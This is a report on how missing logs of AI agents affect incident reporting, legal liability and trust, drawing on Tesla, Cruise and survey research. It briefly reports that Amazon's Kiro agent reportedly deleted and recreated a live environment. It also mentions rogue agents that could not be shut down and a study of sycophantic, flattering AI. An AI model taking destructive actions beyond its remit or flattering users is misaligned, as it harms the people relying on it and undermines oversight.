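| Assesses whether a person can repay a loan | Yes | December 2, 2027 |
| Transcribes appointments | No | None |
| Settles car insurance claims | No | None |
| Pays a company's suppliers | No | None |

The Act's logging duty therefore covers a typical hospital agent only if it influences treatment or triage, and a typical bank agent only if it judges customers' credit or prices their life or health insurance. An agent that only moves money, like the furniture maker's, can cause a large loss without being subject to that duty.

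### Reporting an incident to the authorities

Article 73 requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, which include death, serious harm to health, and serious damage to property. The usual deadline is 15 days after the provider learns of the incident, or 10 days if somebody has died. Before telling the authorities, the provider must not alter the system in a way that could affect a later study of the causes. This rule addresses the problem of vendors that repair an agent overnight and overwrite the faulty version. It is less useful in hospitals, because when the AI is itself a medical device, injuries are generally reported under the existing device rules.

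Article 73 requires reporting only when there is harm, so a security flaw that has not yet hurt anyone does not have to be reported. Pustozerova and colleagues give EchoLeak among other examples. They note that Article 73 has applied since August 2, 2026, although the high-risk requirements have been postponed. If they are right, a provider could have to report an incident more than a year before it has to keep the log that would explain the incident.

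Under a separate EU code of practice, developers of the most capable general-purpose models report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. Pustozerova and colleagues call the code the most operationally detailed EU instrument on incident reporting. Developers cannot reconstruct everything about an incident afterwards, according to the code, so they need to decide in advance what to record.

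American states have also focused on the largest developers. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, gives developers of frontier models 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to alert an authority if people are in imminent danger. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline. Both laws mainly target catastrophic harm and developers losing control of their models, so they would rarely require a report when an agent doubles one patient's dose or pays the wrong supplier.

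California's law also requires much less information than an investigator needs. The report must give the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description, and whether the event involved the developer's internal use of the model, but it does not have to include an activity log. Under the EU AI Act, by contrast, an authority that gives its reasons can demand a high-risk system's automatic logs from the provider, if the provider controls them.

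### What a patient must prove in the EU

*Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), the European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, sets rules for lawsuits that people bring over defective products, including software. It applies to products that reach the market after December 8, 2026, a date the EU corrected by one day in May 2026.

Suppose the digoxin patient is treated in an EU country in 2028 by an agent first sold in 2027, and he sues the vendor. He has to prove that the agent was defective, that he suffered damage, and that the defect caused the damage. His blood test proves the damage, but the evidence of a defect is in logs he has never seen.

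He can ask the court to order disclosure once he has presented enough facts to make his claim plausible. His kidney result and the higher dose that followed might be enough, provided he knows that an agent drafted the order, but his chart does not show that one did. If the court agrees, the vendor must disclose relevant evidence "at the defendant's disposal", and the court can require the vendor to present it in a form he can understand. Disclosure must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets.

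The court must presume that the agent was defective if the vendor fails to disclose the evidence, if the patient shows that the agent broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, or if he shows that an obvious malfunction caused the damage. Once he has established a defect, the court presumes that it caused the damage if the damage is of a kind typically consistent with that defect. Digoxin poisoning is typical of an excessive dose, so the court would probably presume causation here.

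The vendor can rebut any of these presumptions. If it has the log, for example, it might show that the hospital's laboratory connection had supplied a three-week-old kidney result and that the agent had responded sensibly to it.

The case is harder if the log no longer exists, because the vendor cannot disclose it. The patient's best remaining argument is that he faces "excessive difficulties" in proving his case, in particular because of its technical complexity. If the court agrees, it must presume any defect or causal link that he shows to be likely. He might show this with an expert's replays of the agent, or with evidence that other patients with failing kidneys received higher doses. Without either, he could lose because the log is missing.

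A log may also be held by someone other than the defendant. A hospital that only uses an agent is not liable under the directive, so a patient suing the vendor may need national procedural rules to obtain a log the hospital holds. A hospital that developed the agent for its own use, or substantially modified it, counts as a manufacturer and can be sued directly.

The directive mostly does not cover financial losses. People can claim compensation under it for death, injury, property damage and loss of data, but it excludes professional data and property used only for professional purposes. The furniture maker could not use it to recover its £38,400, and neither could a bank customer whose savings an agent had sent to a stranger. PocketOS's customer database would also be excluded. These claimants have to rely on contracts or other national laws, and usually have to prove their case without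 the directive's presumptions.

### Lost electronic evidence in US courts

Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure covers lost electronic evidence in US federal courts. A judge first asks whether the party that lost the evidence had a duty to preserve it. That duty begins when a party can reasonably anticipate a lawsuit. The judge then asks whether the party failed to take reasonable steps to preserve the evidence, and whether other evidence could replace it. If the loss has harmed the other side, the judge can order measures to repair the harm, such as letting lawyers tell the jury about the missing evidence. The judge can impose the most severe penalties only after finding that the party intended to deprive its opponent of the evidence. These penalties include telling the jury to presume that the evidence was unfavourable, or deciding the case against that party.

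Courts do not expect perfection. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting-in-Part Motion for Sanctions for Spoliation* (2016) opens with that point, in a dispute between a car dealer and Chrysler, although the court went on to grant part of the sanctions that Chrysler wanted. ("Spoliation" is the legal term for losing or destroying evidence.)

A party that ignores its duty to preserve records can nevertheless lose the whole case. Orrick's *Spoliation by Self-Driving Startup Leads to Terminating Sanctions* (2020) describes a trade secrets dispute between two self-driving car companies, WeRide and AllRide, in which the judge decided the case against the defendants because they had failed to preserve electronic evidence. Among other failures, AllRide had let its email system keep deleting old messages automatically after the lawsuit began. A hospital that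 deletes its agent's logs after 30 days could make the same mistake by doing nothing. In the digoxin case, the safety officer should suspend deletion on the Saturday when the patient falls ill, because from then on the hospital can expect a claim.

### How recovered data changed *Benavides v. Tesla*

A fatal car crash in Florida shows how much recovered data can matter in court, and how lightly a judge may penalise a company for failing to find it. The car was using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. Autopilot is not an AI agent, but here too the victims needed records held by the company they were suing.

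On April 25, 2019, George McGee's Model S went through an intersection at about 62 mph while he reached for a phone he had dropped. It hit a parked car and then two people standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo. Within moments, the Model S sent Tesla a "snapshot", a package of data that engineers can turn into a video of what the car's systems detected. The car then marked its own copy for deletion, as Teslas normally do.

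The plaintiffs began asking for the crash data and video in May 2023. According to the US District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025), Tesla searched its servers for two identifiers, one for the car's Autopilot computer and one for the trip. It found neither and concluded that the car had never sent the data package.

The Florida Highway Patrol still had the car's own computers. An investigator had taken them to a Tesla service centre in 2019, where a technician told him the data was corrupted. Thadani and Siddiqui report in *Tesla said it didn’t have key data in a fatal crash* that the technician later testified that he had never switched on the Autopilot computer, and that Tesla withdrew this testimony after finding evidence against it. Switching on the computer could have started automatic processes that endangered the data.

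In August 2024 the plaintiffs obtained the computers. They hired a hacker known as greentheonly, who worked from an exact copy of the data to avoid altering the original. Within minutes he found the files marked for deletion and confirmed that Tesla had received the snapshot on the night of the crash. Tesla then admitted that the data had been on its servers all along.

The resulting video showed the car detecting a vehicle about 170 feet away and a pedestrian about 116 feet away, distances it would cover in about 1.9 and 1.3 seconds at 62 mph. Tesla's lawyer, Joel Smith, told the jury that McGee would have had time to react if he had been watching the road. The plaintiffs' lawyer, Brett Schreiber, argued that the car had failed to warn McGee that the road was ending. Even with the recovered data, the jury still had to decide how a safe car should have responded to what it detected.

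The plaintiffs accused Tesla of hiding the evidence and asked the judge, Beth Bloom, to decide the case against it or to treat the alleged defect as proven. She refused, finding Tesla negligent but seeing too little evidence that it had deliberately withheld or tried to destroy the data. She also found that the plaintiffs had suffered no significant prejudice, because they now had the data and the trial was three months away. She ordered Tesla to pay the costs of recovering and testing it. Because the data had survived, she applied the rules on disobeying disclosure orders, not the rule on lost evidence. The plaintiffs' own expert, by recovering the data, therefore helped to reduce Tesla's penalty.

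In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible. The company had to pay $42.6 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026).

Tesla's *Renewed Motion for Judgment as a Matter of Law* (2025) argues that the dispute over the data unfairly swayed the jury. Three witnesses testified only about that dispute. Judge Bloom ruled it irrelevant to punitive damages, but she let the plaintiffs argue that Tesla's handling of the data showed the company knew Autopilot was defective. Tesla also quotes one of the plaintiffs' experts, who told the press that the jury had understood the punitive damages to be for a cover-up.

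It is unknown how much of the $243 million award reflects the missing data. Tesla may be right about the effect on the jury, and an unnamed person familiar with the company's thinking told Thadani and Siddiqui much the same. But these sources all had a side in the case or were close to one, and none was on the jury. If the dispute accounted for even a small part of the award, it cost Tesla far more than the judge's sanction did.

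Judge Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. Tesla maintains that McGee's recklessness caused the crash (Curley (2026), in *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, insurers and other business groups filed a brief supporting reversal (*Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America*). The plaintiffs answered in September that the jury had heard enough evidence of defects and of McGee being misled about Autopilot (Curley (2026), in *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). The appeal remains undecided.

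### Whether the law rewards keeping records

How a court treats a missing log depends largely on why it is missing.

| What happened to the log | EU product liability case | US federal case |
|---|---|---|
| The defendant has it but does not disclose it | The court presumes a defect | Costs, or defeat if the defendant acted in bad faith |
| The defendant lost it after it should have expected a lawsuit | No specific rule in the directive | Measures to repair the harm, with severe penalties only for intent |
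| The defendant deleted it on schedule before expecting a claim | No automatic presumption | Usually no penalty |
| Nobody made it, although a safety law required it | The court presumes a defect if the law was meant to prevent this harm | Usually no penalty under the lost-evidence rule |
| Nobody made it and no law required it | No automatic presumption | No penalty under the lost-evidence rule |

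These rules give companies a strong reason not to hide logs, but a much weaker reason to create them. Suppose a vendor sells agents that are not high-risk and deletes their logs after 30 days. A patient who sues ten months after an injury would have to prove a defect without the logs, and a court probably wouldn't punish the vendor for deleting them.

The EU has closed part of this gap. According to the directive's recitals, which explain its articles, a court should presume a product defective if, for example, it lacks a legally required logging function. But the directive applies from December 2026, and the AI Act's logging duties begin one year later for some high-risk systems and about 20 months later for others. Until those duties begin, a claimant would have to find a logging requirement in another law. The Act will not impose one on agents that are not high-risk.

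The six-month minimum for keeping logs is also much shorter than the time allowed for claims. The directive gives an injured person three years to sue, starting when they know, or should know, about the damage, the defect and the company responsible. A vendor could therefore lawfully delete the logs long before the deadline.

Companies still have good reasons to keep records. Without a log, a vendor may be unable to rebut a presumption or show that the hospital's laboratory connection caused the error. Tesla's defence relied on details such as the four visual warnings and one audible alert that McGee received in the 75 seconds before the crash. Smith called the recovered snapshot "an amazingly helpful piece of information".

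A company's incentive to keep logs therefore depends on what it expects them to show. If it thinks users cause most accidents, it gains by recording what they do. If it suspects its own product is at fault, or has ignored earlier warnings as OpenAI did before the Hugging Face intrusion, the same records could prove the case against it. The companies whose logs would be most useful to victims may have the least reason to keep them, unless a law requires it.

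### Blame and the nearest human

Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" to describe how a human operator can take the blame when an automated system fails, even if the operator had little control over what the system did. The term compares the operator to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, because blaming the operator protects the technology and its maker. One of her examples is the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, in which the autopilot disconnected and the pilots had to fly in conditions that, because of the autopilot, they had little practice handling.

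Incomplete records make this more likely, as in the digoxin case, where the chart named Dr Hale but not the agent. The EU's directive limits the financial effect. If the agent was defective, the vendor cannot reduce what it owes the patient by arguing that Dr Hale should have caught the error. But the patient still has to prove the defect, and the directive does not protect Dr Hale from her employer or a professional regulator.

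The nearest human may also deserve some of the blame. McGee admitted that watching the road was his responsibility, and the jury held both him and Tesla partly responsible. Elish's idea gives investigators a reason to look beyond the operator, but they still need evidence to decide how much control the operator had.

Outsiders lacked that evidence in a dispute over an outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. PC Gamer's *Reports claim an AWS outage last year was caused by an AI* summarises a Financial Times report in which four sources said engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, make changes without oversight, which caused two recent outages. In one, a 13-hour interruption in December 2025, Kiro had reportedly decided to "delete and recreate the environment" it was working on.

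Amazon blamed "user error", saying that an employee had misconfigured access controls and that the involvement of AI tools was a coincidence. According to Amazon, the outage affected only a tool for tracking cloud spending, in one of its two regions in mainland China. It said that Kiro requests authorisation before taking any action and that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected".

These accounts can both be true, since Kiro may have chosen to delete the environment and the engineer's permissions may have allowed it. In Ezell and colleagues' terms, the sources describe a cognitive error and Amazon describes a contextual factor. Amazon's argument is strongest if any tool with those permissions could have caused the same outage, but another tool or a careful engineer might have chosen a less destructive repair. Amazon's account also protects a product it sells. Readers cannot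 judge whether the Financial Times's anonymous sources had their own reasons to blame Kiro.

Four records would settle most of the dispute. Kiro's trace would show whether it proposed the deletion or the engineer asked for it. The authorisation log would show whether Kiro requested approval, and a saved copy of the request would show whether the consequences were clear. The history of the access settings would show who granted the broad permissions and when. If the engineer approved a request that plainly described deleting a live system, Amazon's explanation would be largely right. If the request was vague, or if someone had approved all of Kiro's actions in advance, much of the responsibility would lie with Kiro's design or with the managers who allowed that practice. Amazon's statement included none of these records, but it announced mandatory peer review for access to live systems, which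 suggests the company did not see the outage as only one employee's mistake.

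## How missing records affect trust

A court can decide who pays for an agent's mistake, but doctors, patients and customers still have to decide whether to rely on the agent again. Trust is a person's willingness to rely on something, and trustworthiness is whether it deserves that reliance. When records are missing, people may trust an agent more or less than it deserves. A hospital may be unable to show patients that a safe agent is safe, or may keep using a dangerous one because nobody recorded its errors.

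The digoxin case involves several kinds of trust. Dr Hale decides every morning how carefully to check the agent's drafts, based on how much she trusts it. The patient may not know that the agent exists, but he must decide whether to go back to the hospital. The hospital must decide whether to renew its contract with the vendor. Their judgements can differ. Dr Hale may stop trusting the agent, while the patient, whose chart names only her, stops trusting Dr Hale. The vendor may keep its contract because nobody can show that its product was at fault.

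### How a missing record could lower or raise trust

Without the AI agent's log, a hospital cannot tell a patient why he received too much digoxin. He has to guess whether such overdoses are rare or common there, and a cautious person may assume they are common.

He may also suspect that the hospital is hiding something. He can't tell whether it never kept a log, deleted it, or is refusing to release it, and the hospital has an obvious motive to keep a damaging log from him. His suspicion would not be unreasonable. In the Florida crash case, Tesla concluded that the car had never sent the data, but the data turned out to be on Tesla's own servers.

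Even if he believes the hospital, he has no assurance that it has fixed the problem. The hospital cannot show that it repaired the right part if it does not know whether the fault was in its laboratory connection or in the model. It also cannot tell whether its vendor's latest update fixes the error that poisoned the patient.

But a missing record can also leave trust too high. If the hospital closes the case as Dr Hale's prescribing error, doctors on other wards have no reason to check the agent's drafts more carefully. Similarly, Services Australia had no reason to doubt the security of its Medicare portal in the 12 weeks before OpenAI reported the break-in. Better records would justifiably have reduced trust in both cases. A rise in trust is therefore a poor measure of record-keeping unless somebody also checks whether the agent deserves that trust.

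### An experiment with police cameras

An ideal experiment would show people the same failure by the same agent and vary only what they were told about the log: that it explained the failure, that nobody had kept one, or that the hospital refused to release it. The closest AI experiments tested apologies, warning labels and ways of presenting evidence. None isolated the effect of a missing record, so they are indirect evidence.

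A study of policing is more relevant. For *Do body-worn cameras reduce eyewitness cooperation with the police?*, Hamm, D'Annunzio and colleagues (2019) recruited 508 Americans online and showed them a video of a man trying to open a car door. Each then watched one of seven videos in which a police officer asked what they had seen. The officer made the same request in every video, but his body camera and what he said about it varied. Participants rated his trustworthiness from 0 to 7, based on whether they thought he would care about people like them, had the skills for his job and would try to do the right thing.

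| The officer's camera | Average trustworthiness |
|---|---|
| No camera | 5.33 |
| Recording, but he does not mention it | 5.69 |
| Off, and he cites department policy | 5.58 |
| Recording, and he cites department policy | 5.49 |
| He turns it off without explanation | 5.20 |
| He turns it on without explanation | 5.83 |
| Recording, and he says the public could request the video | 5.60 |

The officer who turned off his camera without explanation scored lowest. The officer whose camera was off under a stated policy scored 0.38 points higher, a gap of about a third of a standard deviation, and did no worse than an officer whose camera was recording. Suspicion of concealment explains this pattern better than a general dislike of missing records does.

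The evidence is not strong, however. Each version had only 64 to 83 viewers, and Hamm and colleagues compared many pairs of versions without correcting for the number of comparisons, which makes a chance finding more likely. Only 54% of those who saw the officer turn off his camera reported noticing a camera, compared with 92% of those who saw him cite a policy as the reason it was off. Across the study, whether a camera was recording explained only about 1% of the variation in trustworthiness ratings.

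The setting also differs from a medical accident because the officer had done nothing wrong and no one needed the video yet. The result is most relevant to what a hospital tells patients in advance. Patients who hear before an appointment that the clinic deletes its AI scribe's recordings after 14 days may accept this as a rule. The experiment does not show how they would react if they first learned of the deletion after an injury, when the rule would look more convenient for the clinic.

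### Apologies, explanations and denials

Much of the experimental work on restoring trust after a machine makes a mistake involves robots. *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025), for example, used a robot that sometimes delivered things to the wrong room or failed to finish its round. The robot then gave participants a short explanation (it had mixed up the room numbers), a long explanation (a smudge on its cameras had confused it, and "a staff member has cleaned the lens"), an apology with a promise to do better, or a denial that blamed the room information it had received.

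The robot can honestly give the explanation about the smudge only if somebody knows about the smudge. The denial also needs evidence, since it claims that someone else supplied the wrong room information. Only the apology needs no records, but the promise attached to it is hard to keep if nobody knows what went wrong. Similarly, a hospital that has lost its agent's log can apologise but cannot honestly give a detailed explanation.

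Experimental results differ on how much this matters. According to *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026), a paper on repairing robots' failures, an apology in which the robot accepts the blame can restore more trust than a denial, and in some conditions a denial does worse than no response. Apologies, explanations and promises all lose their effect as failures accumulate. Trust falls more sharply when a robot breaks a promise than it does after simpler responses. The paper's summary ranks these responses but does not give the size of the differences, so a hospital could not use it to estimate how much trust an apology would recover.

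*When Robots Say No* (2025) describes a review that found mixed results for the same four responses. In an experiment by Esterwood and Robert, none of them restored trust to its earlier level, although the robot kept making mistakes and trust may not have had time to recover. In another experiment, by Bai and Chen, a robot helped people navigate. Blaming the failure on external factors restored the most trust, and attributing it to the robot's integrity was the least effective explanation.

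Bai and Chen's result is hard to reconcile with the advantage of accepting blame, although the tasks differed and an explanation that cites outside causes is not quite a denial. If their result carries over to hospitals, it points to a serious problem with using trust as the goal. A vendor could say that the hospital's laboratory connection caused the overdose, and without a log nobody could contradict it. The vendor might then regain the hospital's trust without repairing anything.

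People also react differently to different errors. *Who's Sorry Now* (2025) studied how users responded when a chatbot apologised and sorted their comments by theme.

| Theme of the user's comment | After a factual error | After a hallucination (invented information) |
|---|---|---|
| Trust depends on the AI's future performance | 11.79% | 20.10% |
| Complete or future loss of trust | 9.23% | 17.53% |
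| The user expects to change how they use AI | 8.72% | 15.46% |

After biased answers, by contrast, 40% of comments described the error as minor, and only 1.54% made trust depend on later performance. Chatbot users can judge later performance themselves, at least when errors are easy to spot. The digoxin patient can't, because he sees the agent's work only through a doctor and a chart. If his trust depends on the agent's later performance, he needs someone with access to its records to tell him how it is doing.

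### What happens when people can inspect the evidence

*PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) found that people trusted an AI system less when they could check its work, contrary to what supporters of better records often assume. In the study, 26 researchers each edited AI-written text with two interfaces. One was an ordinary interface that only cited sources. The other, built for the study, broke the AI model's answer into separate claims and compared them with the research papers the answer drew on. It showed users which claims had support, which did not, and what the answer left out.

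The researchers who took part said they trusted the AI significantly less after using PaperTrail than after using the ordinary interface. But they did not edit the AI's text significantly more, as measured by the number of changes between the original and edited versions. Martin-Boyle and colleagues think participants kept relying on the AI because checking and rewriting took too much mental effort. Participants appreciated the detail but found that it cluttered the screen, particularly when they were short of time.

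The study had only 26 participants, so it could have missed a modest change in behaviour, and editing a text is very different from approving a prescription. Dr Hale would probably recognise the difficulty, though. If the approval screen showed the source and date of every result behind the agent's 30 drafts, she might trust the drafts less and still sign them all before her ward round. The same details could be far more useful to an investigator, who has days to study one draft.

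*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) found a similar gap between opinion and behaviour. Participants discussed a real personal dilemma with a sycophantic AI, one that tends to agree with and flatter its users. Labels warning about this tendency or about its effects each reduced participants' trust in the AI's performance by 0.11 standard deviations, and their moral trust in it by 0.18 and 0.16 respectively. Neither warning did much to reduce the AI's influence on them. A label stating only that they were talking to an AI did not significantly change their opinions.

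These labels gave people bad news about the AI, whereas a certificate is meant to reassure them. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025) covers automated investment advice, which is closer to banking. It examines whether formal verification, a mathematical proof that software meets its specification, changes investors' stated trust or their investments. The earlier studies it discusses had mixed results. Security seals increased trust in online shops, but a 2024 study of AI certification labels found no effect. A 2020 study suggested an explanation: a label can increase trust only in a system whose trustworthiness is below a certain threshold.

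If that is right, a bank with a poor reputation would gain the most from a certificate showing that its payment agent keeps full logs. Customers of a well-regarded bank might not care about one. Neither reaction would show whether the logs could explain a wrong payment.

### What surveys show about trust

The largest recent survey, by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG, found that 46% of people are willing to trust AI systems, for example by relying on their output or giving them information (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025, *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI*). The share is 39% in advanced economies and 57% in emerging ones. In every country surveyed, people have more confidence in AI's technical ability than in its safety, security and effect on society. About 70% believe regulation is necessary, and only 43% think their country's existing laws are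 sufficient.

The University of Melbourne's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge* reports on a survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. The team collected the answers between November 2024 and January 2025, long before the Hugging Face and Medicare incidents, so the survey cannot show how those events affected trust. Its questions were also about AI in general, not about agents whose records are missing.

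In *Patients’ Trust in Health Systems to Use Artificial Intelligence*, Nong and Platt (2025) surveyed a nationally representative sample of 2,039 US adults in June and July 2023. About 66% had low trust in their health system to use AI responsibly, and 58% had low trust that it would make sure an AI tool did not harm them.

The best predictor of these answers was whether people trusted the health system generally. Those who did had 4.29 times the odds of trusting it to use AI responsibly. For example, if 25% of people with low general trust expected responsible use, that ratio would imply that about 59% of otherwise similar people with high general trust did too. Knowing that AI can recommend treatments to doctors made no significant difference. People who had experienced discrimination while seeking care were less likely to trust the system with AI, even after Nong and Platt adjusted for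 other factors.

This suggests that a hospital's wider conduct influences patients more than technical information about its agent does. If so, the digoxin patient's trust may depend mainly on whether the hospital is honest with him after the overdose. But the survey shows only that these attitudes are correlated. People who trust the hospital may be more willing to accept its AI, or some other outlook may explain both answers.

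*Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients* reports a survey of about 13,500 patients in several countries on their views of the technology itself. Of these patients, 43.6% trusted AI to provide accurate information about their diagnosis, and 48.5% were confident that it would improve health care. Among the 211 who described themselves as AI experts, confidence in improvement was 77.3%. This does not necessarily contradict Nong and Platt's finding about knowledge, because they tested people with one true-or-false question, while the hospital survey let patients rate their own expertise. Enthusiasts may be more likely to call themselves experts.

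None of these figures is about banks. Nong and Platt's result gives some reason not to apply hospital figures to banks, because people may trust their bank more or less than their hospital even before AI is involved.

People's stated trust in AI may also differ from how they use it. In the Melbourne study, 46% of people were willing to trust AI but 66% used it regularly, so some evidently use it without being willing to trust it. The New Times, a Rwandan newspaper, reports that in the same study 66% relied on AI output without evaluating its accuracy and 56% made mistakes in their work because of AI.

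In *Without Trust We Cannot Stand*, excerpts from her BBC Reith Lectures, the philosopher Onora O'Neill (2002) warns against reading too much into such surveys. She points out that nearly everyone drinks tap water, although people who really distrust it boil it or drink bottled water. She considers people's actions better evidence than their answers when they have a choice, but thinks their actions show little about trust or distrust when they have none. A patient in an ambulance cannot choose a hospital by its logging policy, so accepting treatment does not mean he trusts the hospital's AI agent.

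### Whether insurers and buyers hold back

Institutions may react more strongly than patients, since they can refuse to buy or insure an agent. Insurers have started to restrict coverage of AI. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) describes three standard clauses from ISO, which writes policy wording for American insurers. The clauses exclude various combinations of bodily injury, property damage and personal or advertising injury arising from generative AI. In 2025, the insurer Berkley introduced an "absolute" AI exclusion for policies that cover directors, professional errors and the management of other people's money.

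Berkley's clause also excludes claims about a company's policies and procedures for AI. If a company were sued because its board had let an agent move money without adequate records, an insurance policy with this clause might not cover the claim.

Insurers, though, mostly cite uncertainty rather than missing records. Joe Lam, who helped write the ISO clauses, told Insurance Journal that AI will create exposures nobody had considered. InsuranceNewsNet's *Who's left holding the risk when insurers drop AI liability coverage?* attributes the exclusions to the near absence of past losses, which insurers need to set a price. Many of the lawsuits worrying insurers don't involve untraceable actions. In a study, the insurance broker Gallagher counted 978% more AI-related lawsuits in 2025 than in 2021, and the largest groups that Insurance Journal lists concern patents and copyright.

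Marketing AI Institute's *The Safety Net Is Shrinking* comes closer to addressing traceability. It repeats a Financial Times account in which insurers, including AIG and Berkley, wanted permission to exclude a technology they saw as "unpredictable and opaque". The account is second-hand, and by "opaque" the insurers may mean that nobody understands why a model produces a given output, which a complete log of the agent's actions would not necessarily explain.

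Missing records could still contribute to the problem indirectly. If a hospital files the digoxin overdose as a doctor's mistake, its insurer will not count it as a loss caused by an agent and will have less data for pricing the next policy. *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, from the OECD's AI policy site, compares the situation to the 2008 financial crisis, when insurers covered mortgage products they could not properly assess. It recommends that insurers reward companies for managing AI's risks instead of excluding them. An insurer could do that by charging less for an agent with good logs, but the paper does not show that insurers have adopted the practice.

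Missing records can also make an exclusion harder for an insurer to use, because an American insurer that relies on an exclusion generally has to prove that it applies. If a warehouse's agent starts a conveyor and injures a worker, and the log does not show whether the agent or a supervisor gave the command, the insurer may struggle to prove that the injury arose from generative AI. That would give the insurer its own reason to want better records.

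It is unclear how widely insurers have adopted the exclusions. InsuranceNewsNet cites industry estimates that a large majority of new commercial policy forms include the ISO wording. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, told Insurance Journal in July 2026 that insurers were still considering their options and that nobody yet knew how broad their exclusions would be. She expects rapid adoption, but thinks some insurers may instead charge extra to cover the risk, partly because customers could reject a policy that excludes AI.

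Evidence about buyers suggests the opposite. An unnamed survey cited by IDC found that more than a third of organisations had already deployed agents in finance and accounting, although most could not verify what their agents did. IDC also reports that 35% of security leaders could not shut down a rogue agent. These figures are as weak as the others in IDC's marketing post, but if they are even roughly right, many companies have given agents access to their accounts without requiring that the agents' actions be traceable.

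Managers may use agents with incomplete logs because they judge that the savings outweigh the risk, because they limit the agents to small payments, or because they do not know what the logs omit until they need them. Only managers who did not know about the gaps would be trusting the agent too much by mistake, while the others might understand the risk they are taking.

### What Cruise did with its video

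A 2023 crash in San Francisco shows that people may respond differently to a missing record than to one a company withholds. The crash involved a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi was a different kind of system from the AI agents hospitals and banks use, but its owner similarly held the best evidence of what it had done.

At 9:29 p.m. on October 2, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the taxi's path. The taxi braked, ran over her and stopped. Its software did not detect her underneath, so the taxi then tried to pull over and dragged her more than 20 feet, according to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California.

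Cruise did not have the whole recording at first. Within three minutes, the taxi had sent a three-second clip and a 14-second clip, but neither showed the dragging. At 12:53 a.m., the company issued a press release that blamed the other driver and did not mention any further movement by the taxi. Employees later said they had not known about that movement. This account comes from Luu's detailed published notes on a 200-page report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, whose investigation was commissioned by the boards of Cruise and General Motors.

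Cruise knew about the dragging by the time it briefed regulators. A 45-second video showing it became available at 2:14 a.m., although nobody at Cruise received a notification for more than four hours. At 3:45 a.m., an engineer reported in a staff chat that the taxi had moved one or two car lengths after the collision. At 6:45 a.m., the chief executive and the head of communications discussed sharing the full video with the media or changing the press release, and decided to do neither. More than 100 employees knew about the dragging by that morning.

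Later that morning, Cruise staff met NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator, by video call and tried to play the full recording. Technical problems stopped the part showing the dragging from playing, and the staff did not describe it. Fortune (2024) reports that the company preferred to let the "video speak for itself". Some employees who knew about the dragging had not told the colleagues due to brief regulators, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024).

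That afternoon Cruise gave NHTSA a copy of the full video and, about an hour later, a written report that left out the dragging. San Francisco's police, fire and transport officials saw the video without technical problems, noticed the dragging and asked about it. Cruise's second written report, ten days after the crash, also left it out. According to Luu's notes, this was because nobody had told the paralegal who filed the report to add it.

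California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permit on October 24 and said it had learned about the dragging from another agency. Quinn Emanuel called the suspension a "self-inflicted wound", which suggests that the company's conduct after the crash harmed it more than any gap in its records did. ITS International's *Cruise says it 'fell woefully short' in aftermath of October 2023 collision* reports that Cruise apologised for "breaching the trust of our regulators, the media, and the public".

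It is less clear how deliberate the omission was. The law firm found that the evidence it had reviewed so far did not establish that Cruise's leaders or employees had sought to mislead regulators. SiliconANGLE's *No intentional deception found in Cruise’s handling of October accident* (2024) states this finding more broadly in its title. In November 2024, Cruise accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation. It agreed to pay $500,000, and prosecutors deferred the case for three years. The admission is stronger evidence of intent than the law firm's report, although companies sometimes accept such agreements to avoid a trial.

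Suppose the taxi had stored only the 14-second clip. Cruise could then have told regulators that it had no video of what happened after the collision, but that marks on the road, which its contractors photographed that night, suggested the taxi had moved. Regulators might have criticised the poor recording, but they would have had less reason to think Cruise was misleading them. The Post Office had a similar choice with Horizon, and also made matters worse by denying what it knew.

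The Cruise case does not measure the effect on public trust. Nobody surveyed the same people before and after the crash, and some people would have lost trust in Cruise because its taxi dragged a woman along the street, even if the company had described this honestly.

The surrounding records showed that the video was withheld, not missing. Quinn Emanuel reviewed about 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 people, and the timestamps on chat messages showed when employees learned about the dragging. A hospital that says it has no log of an agent's run could similarly support that claim by showing its deletion settings and the date the log expired. Without such evidence, the hospital is asking patients to trust its word when they have the most reason to doubt it.

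### O'Neill's case against more disclosure

O'Neill disagrees with the view that hospitals and banks should publish as much as they can. She argues that deception damages trust, whereas secrecy often does not. Patients have long trusted doctors who keep medical information confidential, and friends trust each other without knowing everything about each other. Publishing more information removes secrecy but doesn't necessarily stop anyone from lying.

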